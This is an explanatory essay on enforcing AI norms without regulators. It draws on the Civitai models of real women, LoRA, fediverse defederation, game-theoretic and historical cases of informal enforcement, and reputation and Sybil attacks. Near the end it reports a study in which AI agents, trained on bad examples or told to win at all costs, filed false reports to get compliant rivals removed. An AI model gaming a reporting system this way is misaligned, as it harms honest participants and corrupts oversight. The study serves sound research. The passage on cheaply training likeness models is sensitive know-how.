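# Enforcing AI norms where central authorities are absent or slow to respond

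## What is informal enforcement of AI norms, and when is it needed?

Informal enforcement means catching and penalising, without state power, people who break a shared rule. Clubs, trades and online forums have long relied on it. Members watch one another, and someone who breaks the rules loses business, standing or membership. Many rules about artificial intelligence depend on it too, because people can break them in places where no regulator can step in quickly. Anyone can download some AI models and run them at home. Some social networks consist of thousands of independent sites with no common owner, and some AI services operate from countries whose authorities will not or cannot act against them.

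In January 2024 the Australian news site Crikey reported on two young women who were not public figures, using the pseudonyms Antonia and Skye. Strangers had built an AI model of each woman from photographs of her and uploaded it to Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models. Someone had used Antonia's model to make explicit images of her and these were on the site. People had downloaded Skye's model 399 times in under six weeks. Its maker had trained it on 30 pictures and posted it with her full name, year of birth and workplace. No explicit image of Skye had surfaced in public, and she didn't know about the model until a reporter messaged her.

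Suppose Antonia finds all this on a Monday. Whom can she turn to this week?

She can write to the host. Civitai's policy at the time was to remove any model or image of a real person if that person asked. She can also go to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, who can order a site to take down sexual images of a real person even if AI made them. The United States now has a faster route under the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore it. StopNCII.org collects digital fingerprints of such images so that other platforms can block the same file. She can also sue if she can find out who is responsible,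 but no court will settle the case by Friday. The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach* describes a suit that three women filed in January 2026 against men who, they allege, turned their photographs into AI pornography.

Nearly all of this concerns the images, and the model that makes them is harder to deal with. The FTC's guidance on the new law covers photos and videos, including AI-made ones, but does not mention model files. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, told Crikey that her office had no enforcement mechanism against someone who shares a model and refuses to take it down. Even if the host deletes the model, anyone who has already downloaded it still has it.

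In May 2025, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, clothed or not. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as a condition for continuing talks with companies that handle card payments. So pressure from these companies led Civitai to make a change that the Australian regulator had no power to order.

Many other people are in the two women's position. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Their subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models examined closely, 96% depicted women.

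### Norms, sanctions and enforcement

Social scientists have no single agreed definition of a norm. The encyclopedia entry *Norms* lists three components that many definitions share: a rule for or against some behaviour, sanctions from people other than the rule-breaker, and a group whose members recognise the rule and feel entitled to enforce it. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) note in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that some norms also appear in law, such as which side of the road to drive on, but that norms can shape behaviour without anyone writing them down.

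An AI norm is a shared rule about how people may build, release or use AI, whether or not it is also a law. One example is the rule against making sexual images of real people without their consent, which many legislatures have also made law. A forum's rule that members must label AI-made pictures is also an AI norm, though it binds only its members.

A sanction is a reward or punishment that comes from someone other than its target. It can be material, such as a closed account or lost income, or symbolic, such as public disapproval. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses "enforcement mechanism" for whatever determines how a group detects and penalises violations, ranging from courts to supervision by peers. Informal enforcement covers the mechanisms that don't involve state power.

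The boundary between formal and informal enforcement is blurry in practice. A platform that deletes an image within 48 hours because the FTC could otherwise seek $53,088 per violation is enforcing the law on the state's behalf. When the same platform deletes a clothed, legal picture because a payment company insists, that is informal enforcement. A useful test is what happens to someone who ignores the decision. Enforcement is formal if they face a fine or a prison sentence, and informal if the worst outcome is that others refuse to deal with them, though that can hurt a small business more than a fine.

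### The five steps of enforcement

"Detect and penalise" is a good short definition of enforcement, but it leaves out some of the steps. There are five, and the Civitai case has an example of each.

1. Notice the breach. A reporter looking through Civitai's models found Skye's. Skye herself had no reason to look.
2. Identify who did it. This can mean a legal name, or only an account that a penalty can attach to. The uploader of Antonia's model had an account on Civitai and sold custom models on another site. A host can close an account on that much information, but Antonia would need a name to take anyone to court.
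3. Judge whether the act broke the rule. In early 2024 Civitai banned explicit images of real people who had not consented. It allowed clothed models of real people, and it allowed models that generate explicit images of nobody in particular. A user who combined the two got exactly what the rule prohibited, yet neither file broke the rule by itself.
4. Penalise the breach. The host can delete the file or ban the uploader, and a payment company can stop handling the site's money.
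5. Review the judgment if someone contests it. An uploader might reply that the woman agreed to the model, or that the face is an invented one. Complainants need this step as well: the FTC advises platforms that turn down a removal request to tell the person why.

Different people can take different steps. In Skye's case, a journalist noticed the problem, and the host would have had to judge it and impose any penalty. This division of labour is common where no regulator is in charge, so a single missing step can stop the whole process. Few models will be removed, for example, if nobody reports them or if the host doesn't respond to reports.

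### Downloadable models, the fediverse and cross-border services

Three kinds of place make these steps hard for a regulator, each for its own reasons.

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces good text or images. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is closed. Users send in requests, and the company can refuse a request, record it or ban the person who sent it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can run it on their own machine and alter it without the developer's knowledge.

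Altering a model is cheap, largely because of a technique with the name low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves an original table W untouched and trains two much thinner tables, A and B, whose product supplies a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The result is a small add-on file that people can share and attach to a base model they already have. Most of the models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues were files of this sort. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

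Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The copies run without any connection to the developer, and anyone who keeps one can share it again. For this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible. After Civitai deleted its models of real people, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face, a larger model host, under names such as "Test model". People in several countries often modify and redistribute an open-weight model many times, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. This makes responsibility harder to trace, and it is unclear who should answer for a version that a stranger has altered.

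The fediverse is a network of independently run social media sites, called servers or "instances". It works somewhat like email, in that people on different servers can exchange posts because the servers share a protocol, ActivityPub. Many servers run Mastodon, a free program that resembles X. There are thousands of servers, and no company or agency oversees them all. Each server's administrators write its rules and decide who may join.

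*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) explains that one server has no say over what people may post on another, even when the two are connected. Suppose a server bans AI-made sexual images of real people, but such images keep arriving from a server that permits them. The first server's administrators cannot delete the posts at their source or ban the people who make them. They can hide the posts from their own members or cut all exchange with the other server, which is called defederation. Some administrators also publish lists of servers they think others should block. If enough large servers follow such a list, the members of a blocked server lose contact with much of the network.

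A service is cross-border when the people who run it are in one country and the people who use it, or whom it harms, are in another. Most large internet services are cross-border, and often this causes little trouble. Between late 2025 and early 2026, people used image tools from the American company xAI to make large numbers of pictures of women and children stripped down to bikinis or less. Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom all opened investigations, according to Michigan Public (2026). Those governments were dealing with a known company that had customers in their countries. By contrast, the operator of an anonymous "undressing" app may live in one country, rent servers in a second and collect payments through a third, and an order from the victim's government may have no force in any of them.

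### Three gaps, and what would close each

"No regulator can help" has several possible meanings, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes no authority has legal power over an act or the person who did it. The operator may be abroad, or the law may not cover what happened. According to *Understanding nudify apps* (2025), a paper from the child-protection organisation ICMEC Australia, Australian law did not then prohibit sharing LoRA files, even ones that help people make images of child abuse. Legislatures can close such gaps with a new statute, or with a treaty if the operator is abroad. Until they do, a rule is enforced only if a private party who controls the file or service chooses to enforce it. In other cases, few people would want a government to punish the act, such as when a hobbyist posts AI-made drawings in a forum that bans them.

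In other cases an authority has jurisdiction but nothing to act on. The eSafety Commissioner could order the removal of explicit images of Skye, but none were public, and nobody could tell what the 399 downloads had produced. A wider law would not have changed that. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of models that run on personal computers, argues that authorities could only learn how people use them by monitoring private machines, which would be impractical and violate people's rights. Better detection would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that researchers build tools for tracing harmful models to their origin. Informal enforcers can also watch the places where a hidden model or its output becomes visible, such as model hosts, chat groups and marketplaces.

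In other cases, an authority has the power and the evidence to act but needs months to do so. Investigators have to collect documents, the accused have a right to reply, and courts have backlogs. If the case concerns intimate images posted without consent, people keep copying them in the meantime. New powers and better detection do little to fix this delay, so someone has to be able to act sooner. The Take It Down Act gives platforms a 48-hour deadline to remove such images, so victims don't have to wait for the regulator to finish a case. Where no such deadline exists, those who can act the same day are mostly private parties, such as server administrators, the staff of model hosts, and payment companies.

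One incident can fall into all three gaps at once. The explicit images of Antonia were public and the regulator had power over them, so the problem was how long it would take to act. The regulator had no power over the model on Civitai. It couldn't have seen the copies on strangers' computers, even if it had power over them. Anyone trying to help her has to know which of these problems they are trying to solve.

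Where the state is missing or late, five substitutes can take on some of its work:

- Exclusion: a group cuts off whoever breaks its rules, as one fediverse server does when it defederates from another.
- Reputation: people keep a record of how others have behaved and consult it before dealing with them.
- Community moderation: the volunteers who run a forum, server or software project judge breaches of its rules and remove posts or members.
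- Intermediaries: firms that a service depends on, such as payment processors, app stores, domain registrars and cloud providers, refuse to serve it.
- Volunteer incident response: people with the right skills but no official mandate investigate an incident, warn those at risk and help to contain the damage.

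## Under what conditions do people keep rules that no state enforces?

These substitutes mostly work by threatening rule-breakers with the loss of trading partners, an account or an audience. How well the threat works depends on how much a person values having these in the future, compared with what they would gain by breaking the rule today.

### The arithmetic of keeping a rule

Suppose someone belongs to a group and gets a benefit b from it every month. Breaking a rule would bring a one-off gain g. The others find out who did it with probability p, and if they do, they expel the offender for good from the next month on. People value a later benefit less than an immediate one, so a benefit one month away counts for only δ times its face value. This δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In today's terms, expulsion costs the offender

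δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1−δ)

Expulsion happens only with probability p, so someone who cares about nothing but their own payoff will keep the rule when

g ≤ pδb/(1−δ)

Take δ = 0.9, b = 10 and p = 0.5. Expulsion costs 90, and an even chance of it costs 45. A breach that brings in 40 isn't worth the risk, and one that brings in 50 is. The threshold drops quickly when the conditions get worse:

| Situation | δ | b | p | Largest gain the threat can deter |
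|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Breaches are harder to trace | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Members have less to lose | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Both of these | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Members care little about next month | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the relationship will end anyway, so a patient person who plans to leave next month also has a low δ. The term b is what the offender loses after allowing for their alternatives, so it is small for anyone who can join a similar group the next day or come back under a new name.

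The size of b also depends on how many people join in the punishment. Imagine a trader with ten partners, each worth 1 a month. If the trader cheats one partner and only that partner walks away, b is 1 and the threat deters gains up to 4.5. If all ten walk away, it deters gains up to 45. But the other nine have to hear about the cheating, believe the report, and act on a wrong that didn't harm them. Much of the research on order without the state is about how groups get people to do this.

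Plenty of people keep rules because they think the rules are right, and the inequality leaves them out. It applies to everyone else.

### Ranchers, fishers and irrigators

In Shasta County, in northern California, the law on straying cattle varies by area. Owners are liable for the damage their cattle do in "closed range", but in "open range" they usually aren't, unless the victim had a proper fence. To learn what difference this made, Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, interviewed 73 people, 28 of them landowners, and searched the court files.

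Whether an area was legally open or closed to straying livestock made no difference to how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly all ranchers thought that an owner should keep his animals off other people's land, wherever it was, and that a victim should put up with small losses. In most years nobody filed a lawsuit over straying livestock in the county's courts. The ranchers knew more than the lawyers and insurance adjusters about which areas were open.

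Ellickson's explanation is that these neighbours deal with one another in many ways and expect to keep doing so. They share water, mend fences together and staff the volunteer fire department, and each keeps a rough mental account of who owes whom. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. In the inequality, b includes everything neighbours do for each other, so someone who behaves badly over a patch of grass risks losing far more than the grass is worth. Detection is also easy because the cattle are branded.

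Informal enforcement can involve violence. People who broke the rules faced gossip first. If that failed, a victim might drive the offender's animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Some victims did shoot the animals, which is a crime in California. Ellickson thought that fear of physical retaliation was one of the main reasons for good order.

One large rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, didn't care what his neighbours said about him. They complained to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other ranchers thought, but he didn't. The association's president attributed this to his being fairly new to the county, though he had been there for ten years. Eventually one neighbour sued him, won a $400 settlement and campaigned for the county to close the range. Law therefore played some part even in this well-known case of order without law, since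 residents could telephone county officials and ranchers feared losing the open range. Ellickson also warns that his sample was small and not random, and that it probably over-represented cooperative people.

Shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation canals are a harder case, because each user gains by taking more while everyone shares the loss. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reviewed evidence that some users, though not all, work out their own rules, obey them as long as they believe most others do, watch one another, and punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. Many economists had assumed that users could not solve the problem on their own. Communication seems to help. In laboratory versions of the problem, people overused the resource when they were anonymous and couldn't talk, but not when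 they could meet face to face.

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had collapsed, and drew up a list of what the durable ones had in common. The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions, and a say in the rules for most of the people they affect. Three other principles bear directly on enforcement:

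- Monitoring. The people who check on users are users themselves, or answer to them. This raises p, and it gives the monitors a reason to do the job properly.
- Graduated sanctions. A first or minor offence brings a light penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring heavier ones. Light penalties can still deter. With the starting numbers above, a six-month suspension deters gains up to about 21, nearly half of what permanent expulsion deters. Members are also more willing to impose a penalty that won't ruin someone if they turn out to be wrong.
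- Cheap dispute resolution. Users can settle conflicts quickly and close to home. If a hearing costs more than the breach did, nobody will ask for one, and small breaches will go unpunished.

Ostrom did not mean the list as a blueprint. Groups that get on well may also find it easier to set up monitors and hearings, so some of their success may come from getting on well rather than from the design. The chapter also reports a study of inshore fisheries, which found that users governed themselves better when they had the right to decide who could enter, while the right to sell their share mattered less. Nobody holds an equivalent right to decide who uses a model that anyone can download.

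### Merchants and private judges

Fishers can often see one another's boats, but a merchant who ships goods overseas can't watch the agent who sells them, so the agent can pocket the money and blame the market. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, solved this problem by forming a coalition. They hired agents from among themselves and shared news by letter of how those agents behaved. As in the example of the ten partners, an agent who cheated one member could expect no work from the others.

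Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie called this claim "untenable" in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011). They argued that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. But they accept that some of the traders had trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements informally.

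Greif had already answered an earlier version of their paper in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He argued that courts played only a marginal part in disputes with overseas agents, and that his critics kept citing legal actions that had nothing to do with trade. In his later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he accused them of systematically misrepresenting the evidence. For example, he said one legal case appeared 13 times in 16 footnotes, under nine different references.

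The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that informal ties helped keep the Maghribi traders honest and that the traders had courts. They disagree about whether the whole group boycotted cheats and how much the courts mattered. The case is therefore a good illustration of how a collective boycott could work, but weak evidence that one kept trade honest without help from the law.

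A boycott also requires people to know whom to avoid, which is hard in a large group. A trader might cheat a stranger and skip town, an example that Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, uses to introduce the problem. The paper under review, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), takes the medieval Champagne fairs as its setting. The authors describe a private judge who keeps records but can't force anyone to do anything. Their model works like this:

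1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. If one trader then cheats, the victim can complain to the judge, but only if the victim paid for the check.
3. The judge decides the case and, if the complaint is sound, awards damages.
4. The cheat can refuse to pay. The judge then records the unpaid judgment, and traders who check the record won't deal honestly with the cheat again.

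Traders don't have to follow everyone else's history, because one entry per trader is enough. Each step is also in the interest of whoever has to take it. Traders pay for the check because it gives them the right to complain, victims complain because they may get damages, and cheats pay those damages as long as their future trade is worth more. The judge rules on violations and does some of the work of noticing them, while everyone else imposes the penalty.

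It is doubtful that it happened that way. Almendares questions whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. These findings weaken the model as an account of history, but its reasoning about how a judge with records and no police could enforce rules still holds.

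The diamond trade is a modern, better-documented example. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes dealers who settle disputes through their own institutions instead of the public courts. Members of a diamond exchange agree to take disputes to its arbitrators. A dealer who ignores a ruling can lose access to the exchange, and exchanges in other countries hear about it. For someone whose living depends on other dealers trusting them with stones on credit, b is the value of an entire career.

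But Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that merchants have since come to trust one another less and lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. The inequality suggests how such a decline can reinforce itself. If dealers expect the trade to shrink, their future in it is worth less, so they are more tempted to steal someone's stones. Each theft then gives the remaining dealers another reason to expect further decline.

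### Who bears the cost of punishing?

In all of these cases somebody has to punish the rule-breakers, which takes time, money or nerve. Suppose a volunteer moderator needs five hours to investigate and ban a user who posts fake nude images, and the ban saves each of 20 members, including the moderator, one hour. The group saves 20 hours in total, but the moderator spends five hours to save one and would do better if another member did the job. Every other member is in the same position, so the ban may never happen.

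Enforcing a rule raises a second-order problem, because people can leave enforcement to others just as they can leave others to follow the rule. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom sees the same difficulty first in making rules and then in getting people to follow them. Members benefit from both whether or not they helped. If members are too selfish to stop overfishing, there is little reason to assume they will volunteer to enforce the limits.

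Yet some people do volunteer. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 112 students in Zurich. The students played in anonymous groups of four. In each round every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player's earnings were therefore

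20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

Each player earned 32 if all four put in everything, and kept 20 if nobody put in anything. But a player who put in nothing while the other three put in everything would earn 44 and leave them with 24 each. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

In half of the rounds, players could see what each member had contributed and then pay to punish. The first punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. Further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for the ten points needed to wipe out those earnings. A selfish player would never punish, because punishing in the last round brings no gain, so nobody should expect it then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The researchers also shuffled the order of the players on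 the screen so that nobody could build a reputation.

The students punished anyway, and contributions rose sharply. The averages, out of 20 tokens, were:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

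Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the group's average. In the fixed groups, players punished for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time. Anger seems to be part of why people punish. In a working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, and that these were stronger the less the free rider gave.

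At first, groups that could punish earned less than groups that couldn't, because players were spending tokens to destroy other players' tokens. Groups with fixed membership came out ahead from the fourth round, and by the last round they were earning about 20% more. Groups whose members changed every round came out ahead only in the last two rounds. Players also punished some people who had contributed generously.

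The experiment is good evidence that many people will pay a little to punish a stranger. It is much weaker evidence that volunteers will keep enforcing rules for years. Punishers in the experiment had advantages that a volunteer moderator lacks: they saw every contribution without effort, their fines took effect automatically, their targets couldn't leave, and those targets never learned who had punished them.

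Groups can also make punishing easier. Refusing to deal with a known cheat takes little sacrifice and is often sensible self-protection, which may be why exclusion is so common. The judge in the law merchant model also gives victims a reason to complain by awarding damages when a complaint succeeds.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

People willing to punish rule-breakers don't achieve much if they punish different things. Suppose ten administrators each block servers that misuse AI, but one counts fake nudes as misuse, another counts any AI-made picture, and a third counts unlabelled AI text. A server that breaks one of these rules will lose contact with only one or two of the ten, and can probably tolerate that.

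Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast built a theory of law around this problem. According to Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, they argue that legal order doesn't need a central enforcer, as long as some shared institution rules publicly and authoritatively on what counts as wrongful. That institution might be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no power to punish.

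Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller can cut costs in ways that a buyer may regard as cheating, and each buyer has a private view of what the contract promised. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. One buyer's boycott doesn't hurt the seller enough to prevent cheating, so both have to boycott. If they rely on their private views, one will often see a breach where the other doesn't, and the boycott fails. If both follow the same public rulings, each knows when the other will act.

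This leaves the second-order problem that a buyer who was not wronged still loses by joining a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast argue that joining signals that collective punishment will continue. If one buyer sits out, everyone concludes that it has ended, and the seller can cheat that buyer next without being punished. A buyer who expects to need protection later therefore has a reason to join now.

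This works only if buyers expect the rulings to serve them too. Buyers must be able to bring their own complaints, and the rules must be public, stable, general and the same no matter who is asking. Lawyers usually defend these qualities as matters of fairness, but in this model they also keep people willing to enforce the rules.

The result proves that such an order is possible, but doesn't show how often one will arise. It also relies on every buyer being necessary. When there are only two buyers, everyone notices if one doesn't take part. Hardly anyone would notice one missing server in a network of thousands, so the signal is weaker and enforcement probably depends more on habit, conviction or anger.

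### A checklist for AI norms

Six conditions follow from these cases, and informal enforcement gets harder as each one fails.

1. Identifiable actors. A penalty has to attach to someone, as a brand ties a cow to its owner.
2. Repeated dealings. People who will never need the group again have no reason to fear losing it.
3. Visible breaches. Others have to be able to notice the breach at a cost they are willing to bear.
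4. Something to lose. Frank Ellis had neighbours, a name and a long future in the county, and gossip still failed because he didn't value what it could take away.
5. Agreement on the rule. Otherwise the punishers act separately and each penalty is small.
6. Harm that can be undone. Any threat will fail to deter some people, and the penalty comes after the damage. A rancher can replace hay, but nobody can recall an intimate image once strangers have copied it.

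The three settings from the previous section meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Someone running downloaded weights | A fediverse server | A service run from another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable actor | Rarely | Yes, though its users may be anonymous | Sometimes a known company, sometimes nobody knows |
| Repeated dealings | None needed after the download | Daily exchange with other servers | With customers and suppliers, seldom with victims |
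| Visible breach | Only if the output surfaces | Yes for public posts | Often, since the service has to find customers |
| Something to lose | Very little | Contact with people on other servers | Payments, hosting and a place in app stores |
| Agreement on the rule | Strong on child abuse, weak on much else | Varies from server to server | Varies from country to country |
| Harm that can be undone | No, since copies persist | In part, since other servers can hide posts | In part, since closing the service leaves its past output in circulation |

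The fediverse most resembles Shasta County, and a person with a model on a private computer resembles it least. But several people and companies can handle the same model file, and some have far more to lose than others. The stranger who uploaded Skye's model risked losing an account. Civitai, which hosted it, had a public address, files that anyone could inspect, and a business that needed card payments every month. A threat that the uploader would ignore can therefore be enough to get the host to act. Because downloaded copies persist, the threat works best before the upload or very soon after it.

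## How do reputation systems work, and how are they gamed?

The judge in the law merchant model kept one entry per trader, which was enough for strangers to learn whom to avoid. Reputation systems do the same for millions of online accounts. They record how an account has behaved, reduce the record to something short, such as a score, and show it to strangers deciding whether to deal with that account. Nobody has to order a punishment, because people who have dealt with the account notice and judge what it did, and everyone who avoids it because of a bad score adds to the penalty. Identification is the weak point, since the score belongs to an account and the person behind it can usually open another.

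### What is a good score worth?

After an eBay auction, buyer and seller can rate each other. In the early 2000s, every listing showed the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. About half of buyers left a rating, even though doing so took time and mostly helped other people.

Sellers with high scores may earn more simply because they also describe their goods better and answer questions faster. To separate the effect of the score from the effect of skill, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran an experiment with a dealer in old postcards whose score was above 2,000. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots. A random draw determined which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new accounts he also ran.

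Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots from the established account, which sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The price difference was barely statistically significant. Some of it may also come from buyers' past dealings with the dealer, because his former customers made up a larger share of bidders on the established account.

A good record probably earns sellers more money, but enforcement also requires that a bad record hurt them, and the experiment found no clear sign that it did. The researchers bought items from three of the new accounts and left them one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and buyers didn't pay noticeably less to the accounts with complaints. The sample was small, and the complaints were vague and came from accounts with no history of their own. Resnick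 and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which barely differed between the sellers, and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite another study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

### The price of a new name

An eBay seller with a ruined score could register again and start from zero. That possibility changes the arithmetic of the previous section, where the threat of permanent expulsion deterred gains up to pδb/(1−δ), or 45 with δ = 0.9, b = 10 and p = 0.5. The formula assumes that an expelled member stays out. Suppose instead that a new identity costs c and is as useful as the old one. An offender can then pay c next month and carry on, so expulsion never costs more than that:

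g ≤ pδ × min(c, b/(1−δ))

If c = 2, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, so the deterrent is a fiftieth of what it was. The group could restore the expected loss to 45 by raising c to 100, but that is all membership is worth to someone joining today, so honest newcomers would have no reason to join.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, recount how a woman invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. Members found her out and chased her away. She turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. She was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS. A girl who said she was 15 had fooled another support group, for parents of premature babies, for months. Its members agreed to give a coordinator information proving they were real parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

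Friedman and Resnick modeled whether honest newcomers have to suffer because cheats can return under new names. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost nobody cheats. This stops working if players can change names at will, because other players can't tell a returning cheat from a newcomer.

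Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players often cheat a newcomer, who has to accept it, and then cooperate with that player in later rounds. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again, so people with a good record keep theirs. On eBay the dues were mild. For example, a seller might send goods to a known buyer at once but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear first.

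Dues lower the players' average payoff. If a share x of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 1 − x/(2−x), or about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. A community where people can get new names for free therefore has to treat newcomers worse than they deserve if it wants cooperation.

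An entry fee is a more explicit form of dues. The trouble is that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. They explain the cryptography with an envelope:

1. A member puts a new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
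2. An intermediary checks that this person has never asked before, and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter inside, and the member shows that letter to the community.

The intermediary allows each person only one pseudonym, and it knows who has one but not which pseudonym is theirs. An expelled member can still come back under an ordinary name, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who uses one. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell real people apart.

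### One person, many accounts

Someone with a bad record can escape it by taking a new name. Someone using many names at once can also manufacture a good record or ruin somebody else's, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that large networks can't prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities.

His argument concerns computers whose only contact with one another is through messages. One way to check that two accounts belong to different machines is to give both a task that a single machine couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as a hard numerical puzzle. But machines differ in power, so an attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 members. The network also has to test every account at the same moment, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect accounts without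 limit.

Members could instead vouch for one another. But if a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, an attacker who already has ten accounts can use them to admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with no more resources than anybody else can exploit members who don't coordinate their checks. Among 1,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and get all 100 identities admitted.

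Douceur adds that many systems implicitly depend on an authority. A network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a site that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies. These checks don't stop Sybil attacks, but they raise the cost of each additional fake account, which largely determines how far a reputation system can be trusted.

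### When a complaint can remove a rival

Reputation systems have to cope with false complaints as well as false praise, especially if a complaint can get someone expelled. Ye and Steinhardt studied this with AI agents in three simulated settings.

- Marketing. Each agent advertises a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like.
- Chatbots. Two agents answer the same question and simulated users choose the better answer.
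- Fishing. Agents share a lake whose stock grows back, unless they take too much and it collapses.

The researchers adapted the rules for each setting from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that lost its place earned nothing for the rest of the run. Each run had 4 to 64 agents, half of them bad actors, and lasted up to 15 rounds.

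The researchers created bad actors in four ways. They trained one group on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fish. They told a second group to win at all costs, gave a third the same instruction plus a hint about misusing reports, and told a fourth to use reports openly as a weapon.

At first, any report removed its target. With the trained bad actors, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot settings. The bad actors had not been trained to file false reports, but they filed many in these two settings, where the loss of any competitor helped them. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because the agents that overfished were also harming them most. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents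 were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the rule that removes everyone who gets reported Naive, and compare it with four others. Under Checked, a small language model verifies each report by reading the rules, the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The target is removed only if the verifier finds a clear violation. The drawbacks are that every report requires a check, and that a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round.

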